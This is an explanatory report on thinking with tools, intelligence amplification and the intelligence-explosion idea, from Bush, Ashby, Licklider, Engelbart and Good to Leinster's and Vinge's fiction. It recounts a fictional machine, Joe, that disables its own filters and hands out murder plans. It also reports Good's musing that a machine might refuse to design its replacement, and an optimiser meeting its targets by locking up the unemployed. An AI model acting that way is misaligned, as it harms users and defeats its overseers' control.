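# Moving thinking into tools and networks, and whether augmented humans lead to superhuman AI

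## What it means to move thinking into tools

People do much of their thinking with tools outside their heads, such as notes, account books, maps, calculators and, more recently, networked computers. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge built a January 2011 talk to the American Library Association around this habit. He said that humans have long invented ways to "outsource cognitive function" and do so more than any other animal (Vinge, 2011). His two examples were writing, which outsources memory, and money, which lets people compare things as unlike as a cow and a week's work by giving each a number on a common scale.

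A diary holds what its owner would otherwise have to remember, while a price turns an awkward comparison into an easy one between two numbers. Many later tools do some of each. Vinge thought this outsourcing had grown more varied and more intense over the previous century, and found it plausible that people would fairly soon "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. People could create such a creature by building a machine, or become one by getting better equipment while remaining, in some sense, the same person.

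Psychologists call the everyday habit of using tools to think "cognitive offloading". *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as physical action that changes what a task requires a person to process, so that the task demands less of the mind. Its examples are tilting the head to make sense of a rotated image and setting a phone to give a reminder. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition covers actions that leave the world unchanged, like counting on the fingers, as well as actions that change an object, like writing a note. This report uses the term more narrowly, to mean using something outside the body, such as paper, a phone or another person, to do part of a mental task. People offload memory, arithmetic, navigation and much else, according to *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*. Some philosophers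 go further and count certain outside objects as literally part of a person's mind, a view they call the extended mind.

Intelligence amplification (IA) means increasing what a person can do intellectually by connecting them to tools, computers or networks. Some writers prefer the term "augmented intelligence". IA is an ambition about where everyday offloading could lead. In 2011 Vinge considered the popularity of smartphones the most spectacular sign of progress towards IA, and he looked forward to access to information as fast as natural memory.

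Vinge used "strong AI" to mean a machine whose general intelligence matches or exceeds a human's. (The philosopher John Searle used the same phrase for the claim that a program can have a mind.) Superhuman intelligence exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work, so a pocket calculator that beats everyone at long division doesn't qualify. It could belong to a machine, a person or a group. Vinge called the change that would follow its arrival, beyond which forecasts fail, the Singularity. *Technological Singularity* (2013), a reprint of his 1993 essay, allows for several routes to it.

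### Multiplying 3,847 by 6,295

Arithmetic shows what a tool changes, because one can count the steps. To multiply 3,847 by 6,295, a person has to multiply each of the four digits in one number by each of the four in the other, which takes 16 single-digit products from the tables children learn at school. A person using paper still has to work out all 16, but can write down the intermediate results instead of remembering them.

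The usual written method for multiplying 3,847 by 6,295 goes row by row, starting with the 5 of 6,295. Seven fives are 35, so the writer puts down 5 and carries 3. Four fives are 20, and the carried 3 makes 23, so the writer puts down 3 and carries 2. Doing the same with the 8 and the 3 completes the first row, 19,235. The digits 9, 2 and 6 give three more rows, each shifted one place further left: 346,230, 769,400 and 23,082,000. The four rows add up to 24,216,865. The writer only ever has to remember the carry, the small sum in progress and their place in the working, and they can find their place again by looking at the page.

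Without paper, but with the two numbers still in view, the person has to keep 19,235 in mind while working out the second row. Adding that row gives 365,465, and adding the third gives 1,134,865. The person must then remember those seven digits while working out 23,082 one digit at a time, with carries. Just before the final addition, the person is holding twelve digits in mind.

A thriftier procedure finds the answer one column at a time. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set it out as a formula. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them *a* and *b*. For each place *k* in the answer, add up every product whose positions sum to *k*, then add the carry from the place before:

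$$t_k = a_0 b_k + a_1 b_{k-1} + \dots + a_k b_0 + r_{k-1} = 10\,r_k + c_k$$

Here *t* is the total for the place. Its last digit, *c*, goes into the answer, and any digits before it form the carry, *r*, which starts at zero. Missing digits in a factor count as zero. The steps for 3,847 × 6,295 are as follows.

| Place | Products | Sum with carry | Write | Then remember, with paper | Then remember, without paper |
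|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×5 | 35 | 5 | 3 | 3, and 5 |
| Tens | 7×9, 4×5 | 83 + 3 = 86 | 6 | 8 | 8, and 65 |
| Hundreds | 7×2, 4×9, 8×5 | 90 + 8 = 98 | 8 | 9 | 9, and 865 |
| Thousands | 7×6, 4×2, 8×9, 3×5 | 137 + 9 = 146 | 6 | 14 | 14, and 6865 |
| Ten thousands | 4×6, 8×2, 3×9 | 67 + 14 = 81 | 1 | 8 | 8, and 16865 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×6, 3×2 | 54 + 8 = 62 | 2 | 6 | 6, and 216865 |
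| Millions | 3×6 | 18 + 6 = 24 | 24 | nothing | 24216865 |

With paper the load stays flat at a digit or two. Without it the load grows with every column, even under the better method.

The load of mental arithmetic soon grows past what most people can manage. *The Magical Mystery Four* (Cowan, 2010) reports that working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, has a capacity of three to five meaningful items in young adults. These items last about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. An item can be more than one digit, since a practised person can group several together. Besides holding the digits of the answer, a person may have to carry, which *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* reports puts an extra load on memory and on the control of attention. People adding a long series of numbers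 must also keep track of which ones they have already used, as *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* describes.

In *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2016) measured how quickly accuracy in mental multiplication falls as problems get more complex. They analysed answers from 47 adults, mostly students in Taiwan, who saw each problem on a screen and had no time limit. Participants got 92% of problems right for two digits by one, 86% for three by one, 73% for four by one and 60% for two by two. A four-by-one problem and a two-by-two problem each need four single-digit products, but the two-by-two problem also leaves two partial results to keep and add, which probably causes much of the extra error. Accuracy correlated with scores on a test in which people held several digits in mind and altered them by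 small sums (0.62), but had no reliable relation to tests of remembering letters or positions. Han and colleagues did not test problems close to four digits by four.

*Schemata and Sequential Thought*, a 1980s chapter on neural networks as models of the mind, offers an explanation for why paper helps so much. Few people, if any, can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer, but anyone who has learned the method can see the first step, which is to write a 6 beneath the 3 and the 2. That mark makes a new pattern in which the next step is just as easy to see, so a problem no one could solve at a glance becomes a series of easy ones. The chapter also argues that mental multiplication derives from written multiplication, because people do it by imagining the page. If so, a tool can change what people do even when they aren't using it. The chapter calls these ideas "highly speculative". It also observes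 that people rarely invent such notations themselves and mostly get them from their culture through school.

Some direct evidence suggests that the same person does better on the same kind of problem when writing out the working. Hickendorff, Van Putten and colleagues (2010), in *Individual differences in strategy use on division problems*, gave 362 Dutch pupils, about twelve years old, division problems with answers of two or more digits. The pupils first worked as they liked, then had to write out their working on a matching set. Those who had solved a problem in their heads did better on the matching problem in writing. The written set always came second, so practice may account for some of the gain. The researchers did not test the opposite condition, with paper forbidden, because they thought it would be too great a burden for many of the children.

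A few people can multiply large numbers without paper. George Bidder, a railway engineer who had been famous as a boy for mental calculation, lectured on the subject in London in 1856. According to The Spectator's *George Bidder*, he thought many people could learn to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, but that going further depended on memory. He found the strain very great himself as the number of digits grew. Aaryan Shukla holds the record in Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 5-digit numbers (set of 10)*, with a time of 51.69 seconds, set in Dubai in December 2024. Guinness World Records also reports that he multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers that day in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds. Each of those pairs involves 64 single-digit products. So paper greatly extends the range of problems nearly everyone can solve, but the point at which most people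 need it is not the limit of what a brain can do.

Artificial neural networks run into a similar difficulty. Bai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network that large language models use to predict text, to multiply two four-digit numbers. A network trained only on problems and answers got fewer than 1% right, and a larger one did no better. The first network never learned to produce the middle digits, which depend on long chains of products and carries. The researchers trained another network on worked examples that included a running sum, then removed the steps a few at a time. It ended up getting 100% right with no written working. *Schemata and Sequential Thought* supposes that people move from the page to an imagined page in a similar way. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reproduces a small model's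 attempt at 983 × 43. The model got every partial product right but gave 43,992 as the total instead of 42,269. Its format had no place for a running total, so it had to add all the partial products in a single step.

### Three questions

Discussions of where moving thinking into tools could lead often confuse three questions: whether a person with tools can become superhuman, whether people with better tools build strong AI sooner, and whether the material people have stored outside their heads becomes part of a machine intelligence. The following sections treat these questions separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

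With paper, an ordinary adult can get a multiplication answer that otherwise takes someone like Shukla, though more slowly. That is one narrow task, and a superhuman person would have to outdo the best people at nearly everything intellectual. How much credit the person deserves also depends on the tool, since someone using paper still works out all 16 products, while someone using a pocket calculator works out none. *Outsourcing cognition* draws a similar line between assistive offloading, where a note or reminder supports a user who stays in control, and substitutive offloading, where an AI system supplies ready answers. As the tool's share of the work grows, if the person and tool together do no better than the tool alone, it is hard to see how the person has become superhuman. Vinge's talk contains a possible reply, taken from the writer David Brin, that computers might serve as a "neo-neocortex"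 supplying processing power while the organic part supplies desires and goals. The thinking could then still be the person's even if they did none of the calculating. Whether to call that person superhuman is partly a dispute about words, but it also matters a good deal who sets the goals.

Augmented people could build strong AI sooner without any of them becoming superhuman, if their tools saved them time on the research. The relevant evidence is the pace of that research. A study in which people with computers beat people without them is weak evidence of faster research unless the task resembles the work of building AI. It is also possible that a person who did become superhuman would have no interest in building AI. Vinge listed four paths to the Singularity: humanity plus computer networks, IA, AI, and "Digital Gaia", a world full of small networked processors and sensors. He called them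 "concurrent and interacting", and he hoped that people joined by networks could guide progress on the other paths towards safe outcomes. If he was right, some of the tools that speed up work on strong AI also help people to steer it, and measuring speed alone will miss that second effect.

Written working remains after the calculation is finished, so other people and machines can read it long after the writer has died. Vinge put classical Greek literature at about 250 megabytes and guessed that the text in the Library of Congress in 1950 came to 20 terabytes, neither of which was large by the standards of 2011. He thought much of what classical AI hoped for depended on collections no bigger than these, and he pointed to what Google's translation program had done with the parallel texts of the United Nations. Machines can use such texts even if the people who wrote them had no tool more advanced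 than a pen.

It also doesn't settle what sort of thing a machine made from such material would be. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print and markets, and reject the view that they are intelligent agents. Their comparisons are close to the two examples Vinge gave in 2011. *AI as Social Technology* adds libraries, languages and bureaucracies. On this view, large models are another way of outsourcing cognitive function, and someone who holds it can agree that the machine is made from the written record but deny that it is a new mind.

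## The engineers' programme, 1945–1968

In the two decades after the Second World War, a few engineers and scientists in the United States and Britain began to plan how tools would affect human thought, which nobody had done for writing or money. They asked what sort of machine would most help a person to think, and some also asked how long the person would remain necessary.

### Bush's trails

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, ran the American government's wartime research office. In July 1945 he published an essay in The Atlantic Monthly, *As We May Think*, about a problem he expected scientists to face in peacetime. They were publishing far more than anyone could find and use, and he blamed much of this on indexing. A library files a book under one subject or letter, so a reader has to work down through the classes to reach it, then start again at the top for the next book. Bush argued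 that human memory works by association, with one idea calling up another, and he wanted a store of records that people could use in the same way.

He called his imaginary machine the memex. It was a desk that held its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm, with a keyboard and screens for reading them. The owner could bring up two pages side by side and press a key to join them. After that, the owner could call up either page from the other at the touch of a button. A series of these joins made a trail, which the owner could name and keep.

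Bush gave the example of someone studying why the short Turkish bow apparently did better than the English longbow in the Crusades. The researcher links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history book, adds a page of notes, and branches off to a textbook on elasticity. Years later, the researcher remembers the bows during a conversation about people's resistance to new inventions, calls up the trail, and gives a full copy to a friend, who adds it to their own memex.

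A trail records which pages one person found relevant to which others, information that a shelf of books doesn't contain. Bush expected some people to build trails professionally. He did not expect the machine to build them, because he thought machines could help with repetitive thinking but not replace mature thought. Nobody built a memex, but Douglas Engelbart read the essay in 1945 as a young naval radar technician in the Philippines and came back to it when he planned his own system.

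### Ashby's amplifier

While Bush wanted to give researchers a better memory, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a machine that could solve problems beyond any researcher. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) wrote that people had built a civilisation they didn't understand and that it was getting out of hand. He thought looking for cleverer leaders would not help, because intelligence tests had found few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200. He compared this to the position of the Romans, who may have thought of breeding stronger slaves when they needed a steam engine. A modern workman controlled a thousand horsepower, though his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. Ashby calculated that an amplifier with the same ratio would give a thinker an IQ of a million. The figure is meaningless, because IQ ranks people against one another and can't be multiplied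 like horsepower, and it leaves open what an intelligence amplifier would amplify.

Ashby's answer was selection. He argued that producing a right answer is easy and that a mathematician's skill lies in rejecting the wrong ones. A doodling child might write cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 by accident. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings, so picking out this one takes 73 yes-or-no choices, or bits. Yet the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their turns to left and right are read as a code, spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second.

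Ashby argued that a machine could do better than its designer, though critics said it could only select what its designer had built it to select. He replied that medieval engineers could similarly have said that no machine could do more work than the person operating it. A lever turns a small force into a large one, but the person pushing it has to push further and still does all the work. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace does only a little work, and the burning coal does the rest. The stoker gets more out than he puts in because the process has two stages, each with its own supply of energy.

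Selection can also happen in two stages. Ashby imagined wanting a plumber and knowing only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which takes log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Ashby's one-bit choice has led to a 15.6-bit selection, with the directory supplying the difference, as the coal did for the stoker.

The machine Ashby proposed would work in the same way. Its designer states a condition and connects the machine to whatever needs to change. The machine makes random changes until the condition holds, then stops. Ashby had already built a small one, the homeostat, from four connected boxes, each with a needle. If someone disturbed it, it tried random settings, from about 300,000 available, until all four needles came to rest in the middle. Ashby had not worked out in advance which settings would do this.

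A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits shows how long such a search could take. If the lock gives no sign until all four digits are right, a thief may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve the dials separately, in at most 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 tries. The quickest possible search would halve the remaining combinations each time, with questions like "is the first digit above 4?", and would need 14 answers, since 2¹⁴ is the first power of two above 10,000. For *n* parts with *k* possible values each, the three numbers are

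$$k^n, \qquad kn, \qquad \log_2 (k^n) = n \log_2 k$$

with the last rounded up to a whole number. Ashby's own example had a thousand parts with a hundred values each. The table gives the longest each search could take at one test a second.

| Method | Tests for the lock | Time | Tests for Ashby's example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every combination | 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | $10^{2000}$ | about $3 \times 10^{1992}$ years |
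| Solve each part separately | 40 | 40 seconds | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| Halve what remains | 14 | 14 seconds | 6,644 | 1 hour 51 minutes |

Faster hardware hardly helps with the first method. A machine that made a million tests every microsecond would still need about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years for Ashby's example. The time needed depends far more on whether the problem can be solved one part at a time. Ashby thought social and economic problems often could be, at least for a time, because many of their variables stay constant for long stretches. He added that a searcher can use past experience, or can search a model instead of the real thing, as Leverrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper. These are good reasons to think that the worst case is rare, but they don't establish that an economy's problems can be solved part by part. Ashby admitted that nobody had adequately explored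 the question.

He miscounted in one of his illustrations of a hopeless search. He imagined a chess position with ten men a side and six moves for each man, and worked out that looking ahead two moves for each player would take nearly a billion billion years at a million possibilities a second. He had calculated as if all ten men moved at every turn. In chess only one does, so there are 60 choices a turn and about 13 million sequences, which would take about 13 seconds to search at the same speed.

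A more serious weakness is that someone must still specify what counts as an appropriate answer. The thief only wants the lock open, and can test each combination easily and reliably by trying it. Ashby's sample social problem asked for fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week, and more than £500 a year for every family. A machine that met all three targets by locking up the unemployed would stop there. Whoever wrote the list would have to add a rule against that, then another against the next bad solution. If people can't write down what they want and have to judge the candidates themselves, they may need to give 14 yes-or-no answers to pick one out of 10,000, in which case they have done all the selecting and the machine has amplified nothing.

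Despite its name, Ashby's amplifier is closer to an AI that takes instructions than to a tool someone thinks with. Its designer sets a goal, switches the machine on and waits. TIME's *Science* report on the proposal compared the amplifier to the engine of a bulldozer, which amplifies the driver's muscles, but a bulldozer driver steers the whole time.

### Licklider's interim

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, wanted the person to stay involved throughout. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six sets of measurements of how noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours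 converting the figures and then a few seconds seeing what they meant. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published in March 1960, he added that his choice of what to work on depended to an "embarrassingly great extent" on how much clerical labour it would take.

The figure comes from one man's notes on himself, and he hoped he wasn't typical, but it allows a rough estimate of how much a computer might have sped up his work. If it had done all the clerical work instantly, he would have finished in 15% of the time, or between six and seven times as fast. If it had only halved the clerical work, he would have been about 1.7 times as fast. In both cases the computer would have saved him time without changing how he thought. The gain could have been larger if he had also taken on problems he used to avoid.

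Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. The fig tree depends on one kind of wasp to pollinate it, and the wasp's larvae depend on the fig for food. He thought most existing systems of people and machines were nothing like this. In some, the machine merely extended the operator's arm or eye. In others, engineers had tried and failed to automate everything, and the operators did whatever the machine couldn't.

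In the partnership Licklider wanted, people would set the goals, ask the questions, propose the hypotheses and judge the results. They would also handle rare events that no one had programmed the machine for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and find information. It could also help recognise what was relevant, but Licklider gave it a "clearly secondary status" in that task. He left people much of the selecting that Ashby had wanted to give to a machine.

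For this to work, the computer had to answer while the person was still thinking. Licklider imagined a commander trying to run a battle with the methods of the day. The commander would formulate a problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take 47 seconds to produce twenty feet of printed numbers, which would only suggest a tactic that needed more simulation. By then the battle would be over. Licklider wanted many people to share one fast computer at once, an arrangement known as time-sharing. He also wanted screens that people could write and draw on, and computers that would accept a goal instead of a list of steps. He thought that within 10 or 15 years there could be a "thinking center" that did the work of a library and much else, linked to others like it. He expected these centres to store figures and references and leave the rest of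 the scientific literature in books, because the memory to hold all of it would cost billions of dollars.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He thought machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what people then believed only brains could do, and he was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and making similar mistakes. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much militarily significant thinking before 1980. Licklider worked back from that date, allowing five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", and that those years should be the most creative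 in human history.

In 1962 Licklider gained money to spend on these ideas when he became the first director of a new computing office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department. According to Kita's *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (2003), he emphasised time-sharing, and his idea of a network of thinking centres helped prepare the way for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. His office also funded artificial intelligence research and Engelbart's laboratory.

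### Engelbart's system and the brick

Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. His report for the Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), set out a plan for helping people deal with complex and urgent problems. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defined the aim as making people better able to approach a complex situation, understand it as far as they need to, and find solutions.

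He thought that what people can do depends on their language, their artifacts (his word for physical tools), their methodology and their training, so it was a mistake to look at the tool alone. He called the combination an H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Someone multiplying 3,847 by 6,295 on paper uses all four. The pencil and paper are artifacts, written digits are part of the language, working row by row is the methodology, and school provided the training. If that person had to use Roman numerals, the pencil would be just as good, but the row-by-row method would no longer work.

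For the same reason, a new artifact can make new methods possible. Engelbart described a writing machine, then imaginary, that would let a writer quickly assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones. Typing would be no faster, but rearranging text would be so easy that the writer could put down half-formed ideas early and sort them out later. Engelbart called this intelligence amplification, borrowing Ashby's term but changing its meaning. In his sense, the extra intelligence belongs to the whole system and comes from organising its parts better. The person's native intelligence stays the same, and no machine solves problems alone.

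To show how much a simple tool matters, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to ordinary handwriting and typing. Typing was fastest, while writing with the brick was slowest and produced larger letters. He asked readers to imagine people with brains like ours whose handiest writing tool was that clumsy. They would keep fewer records, do fewer calculations, and probably be less inclined to try out complicated ideas on paper. Engelbart stressed that people can affect the world only through "limited motor channels", such as the hands and the voice, so a tool that slows the hand holds back everything they do with it.

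Engelbart's brick experiment shows that a bad pencil slows writing, which was already obvious. His claims about the civilisation that would result are a guess, though a reasonable one, since multiplication is much harder without paper. Going from a brick to a pencil removes an obstacle, but it doesn't follow that going from a pencil to a computer will help thinking by a similar amount, and Engelbart didn't test whether it would.

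### Bootstrapping and the 1968 demonstration

Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first, partly because they would build the next set of tools. If better tools made them more productive, they could use the gain to make the tools better still. He came to call this strategy bootstrapping. His group at SRI, later named the Augmentation Research Center, followed it by using the system it was developing for its daily work, including writing reports, plans and the system's own code.

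On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated this system, NLS (for "oN-Line System"), live for 90 minutes at a computer conference in San Francisco. Using a keyboard, a five-key pad and a mouse, a device his laboratory had invented, he typed a shopping list, sorted it into categories, and collapsed and expanded it. He followed links from one piece of text to another, as a memex owner would have followed a trail. Colleagues in Menlo Park, about 30 miles away, appeared on the screen by video and worked with him on a shared document.

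Most computer users at the time handed over a stack of punched cards and came back later for the results. The audience saw that a computer could respond as fast as a person worked, and that two people in different places could use it to work on the same text. The users they watched were very skilled and had prepared their tasks, and nobody measured whether NLS helped people solve hard problems. The demonstration was very strong evidence that people could build such tools, but Engelbart's larger claim, that the tools would make people much more capable, still needed to be tested.

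The laboratory declined during the 1970s. Several of its best engineers left for Xerox's new research centre in nearby Palo Alto, which aimed to give each person a small computer that anyone could learn quickly. Engelbart wanted groups of trained people to share a powerful system, and he didn't mind if it took them months to master. Training was part of his framework, but few people outside the laboratory were willing to put in the time. ARPA withdrew its funding, and in the late 1970s SRI passed the system to Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The mouse, linked text and on-screen editing spread around the world without the methods and training that Engelbart thought they needed.

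Engelbart's laboratory is one of the few real cases of people trying to improve the tools they use to improve their tools. The economist Robin Hanson wrote a chapter about it, "Engelbart as UberTool?", in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book about whether a self-improving AI could suddenly overtake everyone else. Engelbart's group got several years ahead of other laboratories in interactive computing, then lost its lead. That counts against the idea that such a group will keep pulling away. But it is only one case, and because the laboratory lost its staff and funding, we can learn little from it about how far the tools could have gone.

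### Good's explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied similar reasoning to machines alone. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

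In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how this might begin. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times as much, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only a little more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Science would advance so fast that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but Good thought people could get round this by letting it improve itself. He guessed the date would be 1978.

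The best-remembered version of the argument comes from Good (1964), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Vinge later quoted the paper when he made his own case for the Singularity.

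Good's definition compared the machine with any one person, but designing an advanced computer takes many people working for years with good tools. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be worse at the job than the whole profession. Good could answer that once one such machine existed, people could build many copies and let them work together. In 1962 he had already suggested that machines able to communicate quickly could act as one, without the delays of a committee. That is plausible, but it makes the speed of the intelligence explosion depend on how many machines people can afford to run.

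The argument also needs each round of improvement to lead to another of useful size. Suppose the first round takes a year, every round involves the same amount of work, and each makes the designers 10% faster. The number of years that all the rounds take together is

$$1 + \frac{1}{1.1} + \frac{1}{1.1^2} + \frac{1}{1.1^3} + \dots = 11$$

so an unlimited number of rounds would fit into 11 years. In practice something else would run out first, but "explosion" is a fair word for it. Now suppose each round is also 10% harder than the one before. Every round then takes a year and the designers get 10% faster annually, which is rapid growth but no explosion. If the gains shrink instead, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the designers never become more than about 21% faster than they were at the start. Good gave no reason to expect the first of these patterns over the others.

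The same arithmetic applies to Engelbart's bootstrapping, except that his designers were people, who had to sleep, talk to one another and learn each new version of the system. Better tools could speed up only part of their work, just as a computer could have taken over only the clerical part of Licklider's. Once Good's machines were doing all the design, no human step would slow them down. AI companies are now trying to reach that point in their own research.

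Good also answered the British computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person when there was already an easier way to make people. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be a waste of money. But he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. Like his figures for the baby and the baby Newton, this estimate assumes that the range of human ability is narrow compared with the gap between a lizard and a person.

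Good wrote less about people and machines working together. In the 1965 paper he described a division of labour close to Licklider's, with machines better at fast, accurate routine calculation and people better at imagination. He went further in his 1962 article, where he wrote that programmers were combining elementary instructions into larger, more intuitive units and could now change a program in minutes instead of weeks. He therefore expected work on AI to grow exponentially for the next eight years or so. His argument was that better cooperation between people and computers would bring AI sooner, and it did not require anyone to become superhuman.

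### A goal in itself, or a stage on the way

By the early 1960s, many people in computing hoped to extend the mind. The Western Joint Computer Conference chose "Extending Man's Intellect" as its theme for 1961 (WJCC, 1961). Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (1964), published in Fortune, described the computer as expanding human brainpower while AI expanded the computer's own faculties. People in computing agreed much less on how these two expansions were related.

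Licklider saw augmentation as a stage. He valued it highly, but he justified it by how long it would be before machines could manage alone. Good thought that time would be short and said little about what people should do with it. Engelbart treated augmentation as the goal. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, a history of his work, calls AI a very hot topic at SRI, so he was making his case among colleagues who were trying to build thinking machines. His case didn't depend on their failure. He thought that the world's problems were urgent, that people would have to face them with whatever help was available, and that a program that could prove theorems would be another useful artifact.

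The disagreement was partly about dates. If the interim lasted 500 years, even someone who agreed with Licklider about how it would end had good reason to work on augmentation for its own sake. If it lasted ten, people would have had little time to benefit from Engelbart's long training before the machines took over. The machines that Good and the Air Force group had in mind had not appeared by 1978 or 1980, so the interim was longer than the shorter guesses.

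Engelbart also differed from Licklider and Good on the person's role. Licklider and Good both described people by what they did better than machines, such as setting goals or using imagination, and a better machine could take over any of those jobs. Engelbart's definition of augmentation included the person's own understanding, so a machine's answer that nobody could follow might solve a problem without augmenting anyone.

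Good did consider one case in which improved people would have to come first. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but he wrote in 1962 that if it did, the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women. He added that the ceiling might last only until these geniuses began working on it.

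## Science fiction about minds joined to computers, 1946–1986

Licklider and Engelbart described in detail what a person might do at a computer. They said less about what a much cleverer person might do next, or what would happen if the wrong person got the machine first. Science-fiction writers took up these questions because a story needs someone to use the machine and something to go wrong. Their stories follow the consequences further than the engineers did, though they aren't evidence that any of it would happen. Writing one of these stories led Vinge to the idea of the Singularity.

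### Leinster and Anderson

Eight months after Bush published his essay on the memex, Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) described ordinary people using a machine to consult a shared store of records. According to the Computer History Museum, Leinster's "logics" resembled personal computers and drew on a network of information, sound and pictures called the Tank. One logic, Joe, has a small fault that lets it improve its own operation. Joe cross-references everything in the store and turns off the filters that limit what people can ask. Logics then offer people a cure for drunkenness, sexual advice for small children and a plan for the perfect murder. The trouble ends when the hero finds Joe and switches it off.

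Joe makes the connections between records that Bush expected people to make, and comes up with answers that nobody had put into the store. The users become more dangerous but no cleverer, because someone who asks for a murder plan gets one ready-made. The story is therefore more about what a machine could make from stored knowledge than about whether a person could become superhuman. In McCauley's *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009), Vinge said that the world had almost caught up with Leinster, and that he used online search from minute to minute. He told another interviewer, Marshall, that the story should have influenced him but had gone right over his head. Walter M. Miller's "I Made You" (1954), about a war robot whose programmed behaviour ends up exceeding its design, did influence him. Two years later, Ashby argued against his critics that a machine could exceed its design.

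Vinge (2005) noted in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that the earliest story he knew in which linking a brain to a computer amplifies intelligence was Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", which the magazine *If* published in March 1962. A direct link to the brain would bypass the limited motor channels that Engelbart complained of that year.

### "Bookworm, Run!"

In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that in 1962, in his last year of high school, he set out to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer, and thought he might be the first person to write about such a link. He reasoned that memory is only information retrieval, so hardware should be able to supply it and could perhaps help with reasoning too. In his plot, scientists tried the device on chimpanzees before the hero. When he described the story to his younger sister, she said it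 sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee, so he decided to write the chimpanzee's story first and save the important one for later. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, eventually bought the chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!", and published it in March 1966.

The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, wears orange Bermuda shorts, reads Tarzan books and has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. He lives in the Labyrinth, a secret maze of tunnels under northern Michigan, in an imagined 1984. Surgical implants connect his brain to an optical computer in another tunnel. William Dunbar, a mathematician on the project, explains that the computer had to work the way the chimpanzee's mind did so that the two would cooperate as closely as the parts of a single brain. Vinge only hints at how the signals travel. They pass through solid rock, no faster than light, and a general starts to name the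 technique but stops at "neutri". He presumably means neutrinos, particles that pass through most matter without interacting with it.

The scientists had programmed Norman's computer over a cable connection to Files, the machine that holds everything the US government knows, including its secrets, and nobody disconnected it afterwards. Norman discovered the connection and copied everything in Files because that was easier than studying.

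At first the copy overwhelms him. Everything he looks at calls up all the related information, so a glance at a vehicle in the tunnel brings to mind its maintenance manual, including the contract number and the penalty for unauthorised use. At the last door out of the Labyrinth he needs a password, but he gets a technical report on the mathematics of passwords and screams under the flood of cross-references before he finds the right reply.

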